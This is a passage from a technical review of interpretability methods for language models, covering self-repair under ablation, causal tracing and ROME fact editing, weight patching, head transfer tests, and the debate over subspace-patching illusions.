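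One is the final normalisation step, which enlarges what remains when an ablation shortens the residual stream. Let S be the step's divisor in the intact model and S′ its divisor after the ablation. If no other component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's direct effect.

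Pythia-160M provides a clean test, because only the normalisation step comes after the heads in its last layer. For one of these heads, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across models, normalisation made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough guide, partly because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it. (Elsewhere in the paper they describe it as a share of the self-repair, which would be a smaller amount.)

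This kind of repair can hide a loss when the experimenter measures logits, but it cannot by itself restore a right answer, because multiplying every logit by the same positive number does not change which token scores highest.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested whether normalisation explains why GPT-2's backup heads become more important when the name movers are removed. With the normalisation divisors fixed at their normal values, about 80% of the increase remained, so normalisation does not explain most of it.

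### Opposition that an ablation releases

Rushing and Nanda's other mechanism involves neurons that normally work against an earlier head. Suppose P adds x to a logit, and a later component N subtracts 0.7 times whatever P adds. Zeroing P also silences N, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. With x equal to 1, this network and the earlier one compare as follows:

| Components zeroed | Answer with P and Q | Answer with P and N |
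|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.3 |
| P | 0.7 | 0 |
| Q or N | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In both networks, zeroing P lowers the answer by 0.3 and raises the later component's output by 0.7. An experimenter who saw only this could not tell whether the later component was a backup like Q, which is idle while P works and supplies most of the answer when P fails, or a component like N, which normally cancels part of P's output and never supplies any of the answer. Zeroing the later component alone distinguishes the two, because the answer stays at 1 without Q but rises from 0.3 to 1 without N.

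Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons did much of the compensating. In Llama-7B, each MLP block has 11,008 neurons, yet the most responsive neuron in the last block compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect on over 40% of the selected tokens. In Pythia-160M, where they checked, the neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt.

Attention heads can oppose earlier heads too. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes L10H7, a head in GPT-2 small that lowers a token's logit if earlier layers predict the token and it has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour a second "love". The head attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

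In the task with Mary and John, L10H7 suppresses the name that the name movers copy, so removing the name movers leaves it with less to suppress. L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, accounted for 39% of the self-repair on this task. By contrast, the backup heads attend more to the name when the name movers are gone, and raise its logit. McDougall and colleagues therefore treat the two kinds of head as different mechanisms.

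### Each ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that much of what looks like recruitment is release, with the compensating components already opposing the ablated one in the intact model. An ordinary ablation cannot test this because it shows how a later component responds to only one change, so they changed the earlier signal by several measured amounts.

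They asked four models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. If an experimenter sets a core neuron to the value v, the dose is

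dose = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is midway between the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the current statement.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. On the true statement, leaving it at 6 is a dose of 1, setting it to 4 is a dose of 0, and setting it to 2 is a dose of −1. Zero ablation is a dose of −2, which pushes the signal further towards "false" than the false statement does. On the false statement, zero ablation is a dose of +2, which doubles the signal. Mean ablation gives an average dose of about 0 if the reference set is balanced, but the dose can be far from 0 on single pairs. In GPT-2 small, mean-ablating one of the name movers gave a dose outside the natural range of −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs.

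Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later directions, most of them single neurons, contributed to the right verdict at each dose. They had chosen these directions because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. The proposed law is a straight line:

contribution = own + gain × dose

A direction with a negative gain is a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A direction with a positive gain passes the signal on. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. All 68 respond to the core, but they did not necessarily pass a test for linearity.

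The evidence for the line comes mainly from doses that the researchers held out. They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, with separate values of "own" for true and false statements, then used it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% (Mistral) to 91% (Llama) of the variance, which shows that the response is smooth and roughly straight. But joining the neighbouring measured points predicted the held-out ones about four times better, and a quadratic curve did better still. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1, so the law covers only the natural range.

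The strength of the gain also seems to be a property of the trained network. Directions whose input weights were more closely aligned with the core's output weights tended to have larger gains, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The weights did not predict whether a gain would be positive or negative.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing a name, using two of the three name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed the law, all with negative gains, and five of those seven were backup heads. L10H7 had the largest gain, at −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next. Of the other three heads, two barely responded, and the third, L11H10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers added L10H7 to the core.

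Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiment covers one task and one position in the text, and that ten heads are too few to show how far the law generalises. They also don't rule out components that contribute nothing in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

### Whether the dose law settles the matter

The straight lines are good evidence against a switch, a component that stays at rest until the core's signal falls below some level. They are weaker evidence that the component normally opposes the core, because Q and N would both pass the test. If P's signal has dose d, Q contributes 0.7 − 0.7d and N contributes −0.7d, so both have a gain of −0.7 and they differ only in "own". A component's normal role depends on its contribution at a dose of 1, which is "own" plus the gain. This is 0 for Q and −0.7 for N.

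Two neurons in Mistral show the same contrast. The contributions below come from their fitted lines:

| Neuron | Own | Gain | Intact (dose 1) | Signal removed (dose 0) | Signal reversed (dose −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L31.n8773 | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 | 0.005 |
| L24.n4907 | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |

L31.n8773 clearly opposes the right verdict in the intact model, and weakening the core releases that opposition. L24.n4907 contributes almost nothing until the core's signal weakens, so "backup" describes it better. Both are counterweights under the paper's definition. For about nine of the 52 counterweights, the sum of "own" and the gain is positive, which means that they already help the right verdict a little in the intact model. Released opposition therefore seems to describe most counterweights in these experiments, including the strongest, but not all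 of them.

It fits L10H7 in GPT-2 too, but it is less convincing for the backup heads. As a group, they already added 0.57 to the logit difference before anyone removed the name movers. Their negative gains show that they do less while the name movers work, which is also what we would expect of backups. (Ahmad and colleagues count effects that pass through later components, whereas the 0.57 is only the direct contribution, so the two measurements could differ for some heads.)

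"Backup" may also describe a head's role in one task rather than its role in the model. Rushing and Nanda observed the backup name movers copying names on ordinary text without any ablation. They suggest that an earlier component signals that the text needs a name, and that the first capable head to respond cancels the signal. A later head would then take over whenever the signal remained, even if training had never selected that head as a spare. This is speculative, and they note that some important kinds of head don't seem to have such substitutes.

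### When compensation changes the ranking

Compensation does little harm to a search for important components if it shrinks every effect by a similar proportion. Suppose three heads have direct effects of 2, 0.5 and 0.4, and later components compensate for 70% of each loss. The measured effects are then 0.6, 0.15 and 0.12, so the heads keep the same ranking. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components usually matter much more than the rest, so partial compensation will often leave them ranked highest.

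Ablation can rank heads in the wrong order when later components compensate almost fully for the loss of one head but not for the loss of others. If the losses from removing three heads would be 2.0, 0.5 and 0.4, and later components compensate for 90% of the first and none of the other two, the measured effects are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, and the most important head ranks last. If they compensate for more than the whole loss, a helpful head appears harmful. Rushing and Nanda found that head L20H14 in Pythia-410M often had a substantial direct effect, but the change in the logit after ablation showed no clear relation to it. Comparing that head with others by ablation could easily give the wrong order.

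McGrath and colleagues found that direct and total effects correlated poorly except in late layers. This is weaker evidence that compensation changes the ranking, because the two measures can disagree without it. Early layers have almost no direct effect but can still have a large total effect through the layers that use their output.

A single ablation can also both cause extra harm, by creating an unfamiliar input, and prompt backup components to compensate. These effects may partly cancel each other, so a small measured effect does not show that either was small.

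Backups will usually rank too low, because the intact model makes little use of them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked GPT-2's heads by how much their effects grew after the name movers were removed, and its score for finding backups was 0.941, compared with 0.603 when it ranked them by their effects in the intact model. When other sets of three heads were removed instead, with similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, no better than chance. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general.

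## Components that relay a signal and components that produce it

Unlike backups, relays can rank too high in ablation experiments. A relay gathers or passes on a signal that an earlier component, the source, computed. The sixth nerve is a relay because it doesn't determine where the eye should look, but cutting it stops the eye from turning outward. If a signal in a network can reach the output only through one relay, ablating the relay does as much harm as ablating the source, and patching either one restores the behaviour.

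Suppose a network receives two bits and should output their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Component S computes the exclusive-or, and component R copies S's output to the answer. Before training, R already copied its input, but S always output 0.

| Network | Bits | Intervention | S | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1, 0 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained | 1, 1 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
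| Trained | 1, 1 | Patch S from the run on 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained | 1, 1 | Patch R from the run on 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Untrained | 1, 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrained | 1, 0 | Insert S's trained weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Untrained | 1, 0 | Insert R's trained weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patching S or R changes the answer from 0 to 1, fully restoring the behaviour. Ablation doesn't distinguish them either, because zeroing one or the other makes the network always answer 0. Recording R while patching S would show that R depends on S, but S could itself be copying the result from an earlier component.

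Moving trained weights into the untrained copy does distinguish S from R. With S's trained weights, the copy answers correctly on all four possible inputs, while R's trained weights change nothing. Patching in R's activation from the trained network would not show this difference, because that activation already contains the result and would also give the right answer.

### Causal tracing of facts

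Much of the research on this problem concerns where language models store facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising. For the corrupted run, they kept the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", but added random noise to the vectors that encode the subject, "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. They then restored one internal state at a time to its clean value. The effect of restoring a state is

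indirect effect = P(right answer, noise and one state restored) − P(right answer, noise only)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 for the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

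The figure for the residual stream cannot show which component produced the signal, because restoring the stream at a token also restores the contributions of every earlier layer at that token. Meng and colleagues partly addressed this by restoring a state while keeping the MLP blocks at that token fixed to their noisy outputs. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The early signal therefore seems to depend on the middle MLP blocks. These blocks probably do more than relay the signal, because the residual stream would carry it past them anyway.

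Meng and colleagues proposed that these blocks take in a subject and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME, which changes one weight matrix W in one MLP block. They treat W as a memory that converts a key, the pattern of neuron activations a subject produces, into a value, the vector the block adds to the residual stream. For a new fact with key k and value v, the edited matrix is

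Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C summarises the keys that other text produces, and including it keeps changes to other facts small. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v, so the subject now retrieves the new fact.

After researchers used ROME to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model's output in other contexts also described him as a physician. In a test of 7,500 edits, the new answer became more likely than the old one almost every time with the original prompt and 96.4% of the time with a reworded prompt. Edits generalised best at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to the layers that tracing had identified.

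Meng and colleagues took successful edits as confirmation that the middle MLP blocks store the facts. But they conjectured that any of these blocks could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows only that a block can hold a fact, not that it held the fact before the edit.

### Why tracing may not show where to edit

The results of tracing and editing agreed when averaged across facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether they also agreed for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the lost probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs around a given layer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at that layer and measured how far its probability rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

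If an edit works best where the model stores the fact, edit success at a layer should rise with how strongly the fact appears to be stored there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in edit success each measurement could explain. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. The small increase is less striking than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. The choice of layer therefore mostly separated the last layer from the others, which left little variation for the tracing result to explain.

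Their other experiments are more convincing because edit success varied more. They used four editing methods to try to erase a fact, strengthen it, or force the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject. The choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation in edit success, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most consistently when the model had to answer despite the noise, the task most like tracing.

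Hase and colleagues argue that tracing answers a different question from editing, not that it is useless. Tracing shows where a model's activations carry a fact as the model processes a prompt, while an editor wants to know which weights to change to get a different answer. An edit at one layer may override what several others contribute. This distinction is a good defence of tracing, but if it holds, a successful edit is little evidence that the trace found the right place.

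Later work suggests that how closely tracing and editing results agree depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares them in two models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. Across layers, the two results correlated at 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing identified. The high correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because tracing can match editing success across layers on average without identifying the best layer to edit for a particular fact.

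The traced location can also change with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16 for one prompt, layer 12 for another and layer 20 for a third. These are only a few examples, but they make it hard to assign the fact to a single layer.

### Editing the source of a fact

In the small network, an experimenter could change the answer by editing R, but S would still output the exclusive-or. Any other component that read S's output would still receive the old result. Editing a relay may therefore work on the prompt the experimenter used but fail on another prompt for which the network gets the information by a different route.

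Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found a difference of this kind in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They suspected that methods that trace only the final output favour components that extract a fact and put it into the answer, so they looked for the components that first add the fact. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the activations at each layer, and selected the MLP blocks where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest.

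The researchers then trained the models to give wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the selected weights. Edits to these MLP blocks held up better when the same questions were asked in multiple-choice form. Models edited this way also recovered less of the original facts when they were retrained on the other half. Edits guided by output tracing often did no better than changing the whole model.

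Editing randomly chosen MLP blocks, or all of them, also worked less well, so the advantage did not come just from editing MLP blocks. Guo and colleagues also found output tracing a poor guide, so their result doesn't overturn the finding of Hase and colleagues. It suggests that finding the source can help with editing, and that researchers should test an edit with reworded questions before treating it as evidence about location.

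### Edits at randomly chosen heads

Editing experiments often lack a comparison with equally good edits elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made this comparison for a well-known method of making a model more truthful. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Following that method, they trained a classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones and chose the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. They then added to each chosen head's output a vector pointing from its average output on false answers to its average on true ones.

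These edits made the answers more truthful while keeping them informative. The same kind of edit at 16 random sets of 16 heads had much less effect, often none that was noticeable, and the difference was significant (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). By the usual standards, this would be strong evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

However, Wang and Veitch realised that the comparison favoured the chosen heads. The method uses the same activations to choose the heads and calculate the vectors, so a head with a poor classifier may also get a poor vector. They therefore used training to find the best edit they could for each set of heads. With these edits, the chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning all the heads, but so did many of the random sets. Next, they tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked about as well as fine-tuning all the heads, and none of the five had an accurate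 classifier.

If that proportion held across the model, about 200 single heads would be good enough, although a sample of 24 is too small for a reliable estimate. Each edit changed the output of only one head, but the strength of the change could depend on the outputs of every head in that layer. The experiment therefore shows that an experimenter can introduce truthfulness through many different heads, but not that each of those heads contains the information by itself.

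*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, the ICLR Blogposts version of the paper, discusses what "localised" could mean. In the weakest sense, it means that editing a place can change the behaviour, which any successful edit shows. In the strongest sense, it means that the place is unique or at least necessary. Wang and Veitch see no useful intermediate sense in which a behaviour is localised to a place that is no better than a random one.

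This seems right as a criticism of editing experiments, which test what a head can be made to do. But claims about location are usually about what a head already does, and the unedited model may still use the 16 chosen heads to carry information about truth, even if other heads can be trained to do the same. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which is weak evidence that they are special in some way.

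### Weight Patching

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for sources directly by applying the test from the small network to real models. This required two versions of a model with the same architecture: a base version and one trained further to follow instructions. They copied the weights of one attention head or neuron from the instruction-tuned version into the base version and measured the change on the same prompt. Earlier researchers had moved larger groups of weights in this way. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) calls this grafting, and *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) extends it to particular tokens.

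Sun and colleagues studied six instructions, such as writing only in capital letters or using no commas. Because a model has to follow these throughout its answer, the next token alone is a poor measure of success. They instead averaged the difference in the tuned model's residual stream with and without the instruction, which gave a direction that represents the instruction. If F is how closely a model's state matches this direction, the score for component c is the average over prompts of

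E(c) = [F(base with c's tuned weights) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

For example, if F is 0.2 in the base model and 0.8 in the tuned model, and copying one neuron's weights raises the base model's F to 0.35, the neuron's score is 0.15/0.6, or 25%. For comparison, Sun and colleagues also patched each component's activation from the tuned model into the base model.

For the instruction to use capital letters, activation patching mostly identified heads in the middle layers, while weight patching tended to identify neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the middle heads severely damaged the tuned model, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of the behaviour. Removing the early neurons was also harmful, and restoring them recovered much more. Neurons in later layers were necessary too, and restoring them recovered much of the behaviour.

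Sun and colleagues therefore propose that early neurons introduce the instruction's signal, middle heads gather it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into words. The middle heads also attended more to the instruction than the same heads did in the base model, which is consistent with them relaying the signal.

As a further check, they traced the 20 heads ranked highest by activation patching back to the neurons that feed into them. Averaged over heads and tasks, 34% to 37% of these neurons, depending on the model, matched those found by weight patching. This supports a link between the early neurons and the middle heads, but some overlap was to be expected because both searches tend to pick out neurons whose weights changed in a way that moves the same internal state in the right direction.

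The comparison between heads and neurons may not be entirely fair. For a neuron, Sun and colleagues moved all the weights that define its input and output. For a head, they moved only the query and output weights, because several heads can share key and value weights. A head that learned mainly through its key or value weights would therefore score too low, and might look like a relay when it was partly a source.

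Testing every neuron exactly is also slow. It took about 25 hours for a 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter model. A gradient-based estimate took seconds, but its top 1,000 neurons overlapped with the exact list by 80% in the smaller model and only 49% in the larger one. The estimate is therefore better for choosing candidates than for deciding which neurons are sources.

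A more basic limit is that weight patching finds what training changed, which is only one meaning of "responsible". Suppose S already computed the exclusive-or before training, while R always output 0, and training taught R to copy. Moving R's weights would then restore the behaviour and moving S's would do nothing, so the test would identify R, even though S computes the exclusive-or in both versions. Similarly, an early neuron with a high score might produce a new signal or strengthen one that the base model already had.

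Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the sources they identify are relative to the two models they compare. Researchers who have only one version of a model cannot use the method. Checking such methods properly requires knowing where the information really is. *LACUNA* (2026) makes this possible for methods that remove knowledge: before training a model, it fixes where the model will store that knowledge.

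### Moving a head's activation to another prompt

A component can pass several common tests without carrying the computation that an experimenter attributes to it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separated four kinds of evidence about attention heads:

- Ablating the head harms the behaviour.
- A simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's output.
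- After an ablation, restoring the head's original output repairs the damage on the same prompt.
- Moving the head's output to a prompt that asks for a different computation changes the answer to fit the original computation.

Quirke looked for such heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and times. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing five heads made the right answers to time questions about 6.5 times less likely. The most important of them, L0H0, seemed a good candidate for a head that signals whether to add or subtract. Restoring its output as the model processed the question repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, but restoring it only during the answer repaired 6%.

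Quirke then moved L0H0's output from a question about adding hours to one about subtracting them. The answer to the addition question became about 3.4 times more likely, as expected if the head carried the instruction to add. But in a control where both questions asked for the same operation, the source question's answer became about 3.8 times more likely. Even answers in the wrong format became more likely. The head therefore seemed to carry general information about the question, with no sign of a separate instruction to add.

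Quirke's main table lists eight heads or groups of heads that mattered mainly while the model processed the question, and none transferred the computation. For example, on questions about properties of numbers in Llama-3-8B, restoring L0H5 repaired all the damage from ablating it, but moving its output to a different question had almost no effect.

These results are good evidence that passing the first three tests doesn't establish that a component would pass the fourth. They are weaker evidence about which heads are sources, because even a true source could fail the transfer test. That test detects components whose output determines which operation the rest of the model performs, but a component that performs the operation itself may output only the result. In the small network, for example, S computes the exclusive-or and outputs a 0 or a 1. Moving that output into a network that should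 compute whether both bits are 1 would transfer the value but not the rule for computing it.

Quirke also checked whether the intervention could detect a transferable state when one existed. In Qwen, a vector already known to carry a task raised success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but it never changed the answer when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a small network that Quirke trained to add and subtract, a similar intervention overrode the prompt, but only one of three training runs produced a suitable state.

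The failures in the larger models could therefore mean that no transferable state exists, or that the intervention was too weak to override an explicit request. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and did not test whether MLP blocks or larger groups of heads carry such a state.

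## Patches that give the right answer through an unused pathway

When Quirke moved a head's whole output to another prompt, the inserted value was one that the head does produce. Researchers often patch a single direction instead, because a network may represent a feature, such as whether a noun is plural, as a direction spanning many neurons. Changing an activation along one direction can create a combination of values that no prompt produces, and this combination may change the answer through a pathway the network does not normally use. An experimenter who sees the predicted answer may then wrongly conclude that the network normally uses that direction.

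To patch along a direction, the experimenter changes one activation until it extends as far along the direction as another does, and leaves the rest of it alone. If *a* is the activation in the current run, *b* is the activation from the other run, and *v* is a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction, then

patched *a* = *a* + (*b*·*v* − *a*·*v*) *v*

There are too many directions to try one at a time, so experimenters usually find *v* by training. In distributed alignment search (DAS), the model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts *v* until the patch makes the model give the answer the experimenter's hypothesis predicts.

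### How two useless directions make a useful one

Suppose a component outputs two numbers, (1, 0) on one prompt and (−1, 0) on another. Nothing later in the network depends on the first number. Any nonzero value of the second would change the network's output, but it is 0 on both prompts, so the component has no effect on either answer.

Next, we patch the first run from the second along the diagonal, *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The activation (1, 0) has component 1/√2 along *v*, and (−1, 0) has component −1/√2, so the patch adds −√2 *v* = (−1, −1) to the first activation. The result is (0, −1). The second number, which is 0 on both prompts, is now −1, and the output changes.

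Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant. They put both into a small network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so it always equals x, and the signal travels through h₃. The table shows the results of patching activations from the run on x = −1 into the run on x = 1.

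| What the experimenter patches | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | −1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The diagonal of h₁ and h₂ | 0, −1, 1 | −1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, −1 | −1 |

The diagonal patch gives the same output as patching h₃, so an experimenter who looked only at the output could not tell which pathway the network normally uses. Replacing h₁ and h₂ completely does not change the output, so in this network a partial patch has a larger effect than the full one.

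### A direction in an idle MLP block

MLP blocks in real transformers can easily contain such pairs. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions. At least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity therefore have no effect on the stream. Activity in these dimensions can still differ between prompts, because the neurons respond to whatever the stream contains. Other combinations of neurons can write almost any vector to the stream, including one that later heads would respond to. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect a misleading direction in almost any MLP block that lies between two components communicating through the stream, even if the block has no role in the task.

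Makelov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small's choice between Mary and John. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers use this signal to find the other name. Earlier experiments on whole components had found no significant role for the MLP block in layer 8. They used DAS to look for the signal in that block's neurons, and separately in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names.

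| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part the stream ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

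A fall of 100% removes the model's preference for the right name, and a larger fall reverses it. Patching the trained direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the preference, although replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened it. Most of this patch's effect depended on activity that never reaches the residual stream. By contrast, all three patches had similar effects in the residual stream.

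The test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences, so memorised names cannot explain the result. More tellingly, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect after the experimenters replaced the block's weights with random numbers. Training had given those random weights no role, so finding such a direction is poor evidence that an MLP block plays one.

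The same problem may help to explain Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing does not predict where edits work. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching along that direction often made the model swap one answer for the other, while patching the whole MLP activation had little effect. They also found that ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 were very similar to an intervention along a single direction, and that this intervention lost almost all its effect without the part of the direction that has no effect on the stream. An edit could therefore create a new route in a block that never stored the fact.

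### Whether this is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion. The developers of DAS disagree and think the direction is a real property of the network. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to both the test for an illusion and the evidence.

The test is to remove the part of the direction that the next weights map to zero and see whether the effect shrinks. Wu and colleagues apply it to h₃, which everyone agrees is the normal route in the small network. The output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so removing that part of h₃'s direction turns (0, 0, 1) into (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector keeps only 20% of the effect, so h₃ seems to fail the test even though it is the correct answer.

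But the 20% depends on leaving the vector short. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and after rescaling, the patch has its full effect. (Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, which appears to be a mistake.) Rescaling doesn't fully fix the test, because the misleading diagonal now passes too. Only one combination of the three units affects the output, so removing the part of each direction that doesn't affect it leaves the same combination in both cases. The test works better if h₁ and h₂ form one component and h₃ is part of a residual stream that bypasses it, as in GPT-2. Removing the part of the diagonal that doesn't affect the output then leaves only h₂, and patching h₂ does nothing.

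The verdict therefore depends on where the boundaries between components are drawn. Makelov and colleagues accept this and note that the diagonal could look like the normal route if the three units were described in rotated coordinates. They keep the usual boundaries because attention heads and MLP blocks seem to have different functions.

Makelov and colleagues also consider that the idle block may contain two signals that normally cancel. In the small network, h₁ + h₂ pushes the output one way and h₁ − h₂ pushes it equally far the other way. A diagonal patch changes only the first, so the two no longer cancel. They find this less plausible for real models, since nearly every idle MLP block would need such a balanced pair, and the random weights produced the same effect.

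Wu and colleagues agree that the geometry is common but consider it simply a fact about how networks represent things. On either interpretation, whether the block is idle or contains two signals that cancel, it does not help to choose the name in an ordinary run, so someone who concluded from the patch that the block normally supplies the signal would have mislocated the behaviour.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the evidence is partly right. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, although the model gets 91.6% of them right, and they would have counted so low a score as finding nothing. They add that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can mean very little. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. But GPT-2 favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, so halving its logit difference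 would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1, a substantial effect for one direction in one block.

The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. A direction trained on a single pair of facts may produce only one particular answer, and there is no reason to expect it to work on other facts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the original paper, says that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply.

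Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on the same task and measured the share of answers that changed. It was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, 48% in that layer's attention output and 4% in its MLP neurons. An experimenter who required a high score on this task would therefore have chosen attention over the MLP, in agreement with the earlier work on whole components.

### How far patches leave the natural distribution

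In the two-coordinate example, the patch works only because it creates an activation that never occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues proved that their example of the disc is typical. Patching some neurons but not others will produce an unnatural activation for some pair of inputs, unless each neuron can take any of its natural values regardless of the values of the others. If the natural activations form a connected region without dents, this exception holds only when the region is a box whose sides line up with the neuron axes.

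They then tested three methods in language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and a version of DAS. With all three, the distribution of altered activations differed from the natural one by more than natural samples differed from each other. Unnatural activations are therefore common, but these measurements don't show how often they lead to wrong conclusions.

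Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural distribution harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In one example, a network adds the outputs of three units and assigns the input to class A if the total is above 0. Class A inputs activate the first or the second unit, class B inputs activate neither, and no natural input activates the third. When the experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to two class B activations, the network assigns both to class A. One total rises to 0.25 through the first unit, while the other rises to 0.5 entirely through the third.

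They suggest moving a patched activation back to the nearest natural one to see whether the effect survives. In this example, the total that came from the third unit drops to 0, as it should. But both patched activations move to the same point, so the total that came from the first unit also drops to 0. The check can show that a result depends on unnatural values, but not that it depends on an unused unit.

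A patch can also seem harmless on the prompts an experimenter tests but cause trouble on others. In Grant and colleagues' extended version of the network, a signal from the surrounding context had to exceed 1 before the network would output a third class. After the patch, a signal of 0.75 was enough. An experimenter who tested only contexts with signals below 0.75 would not have noticed the change.

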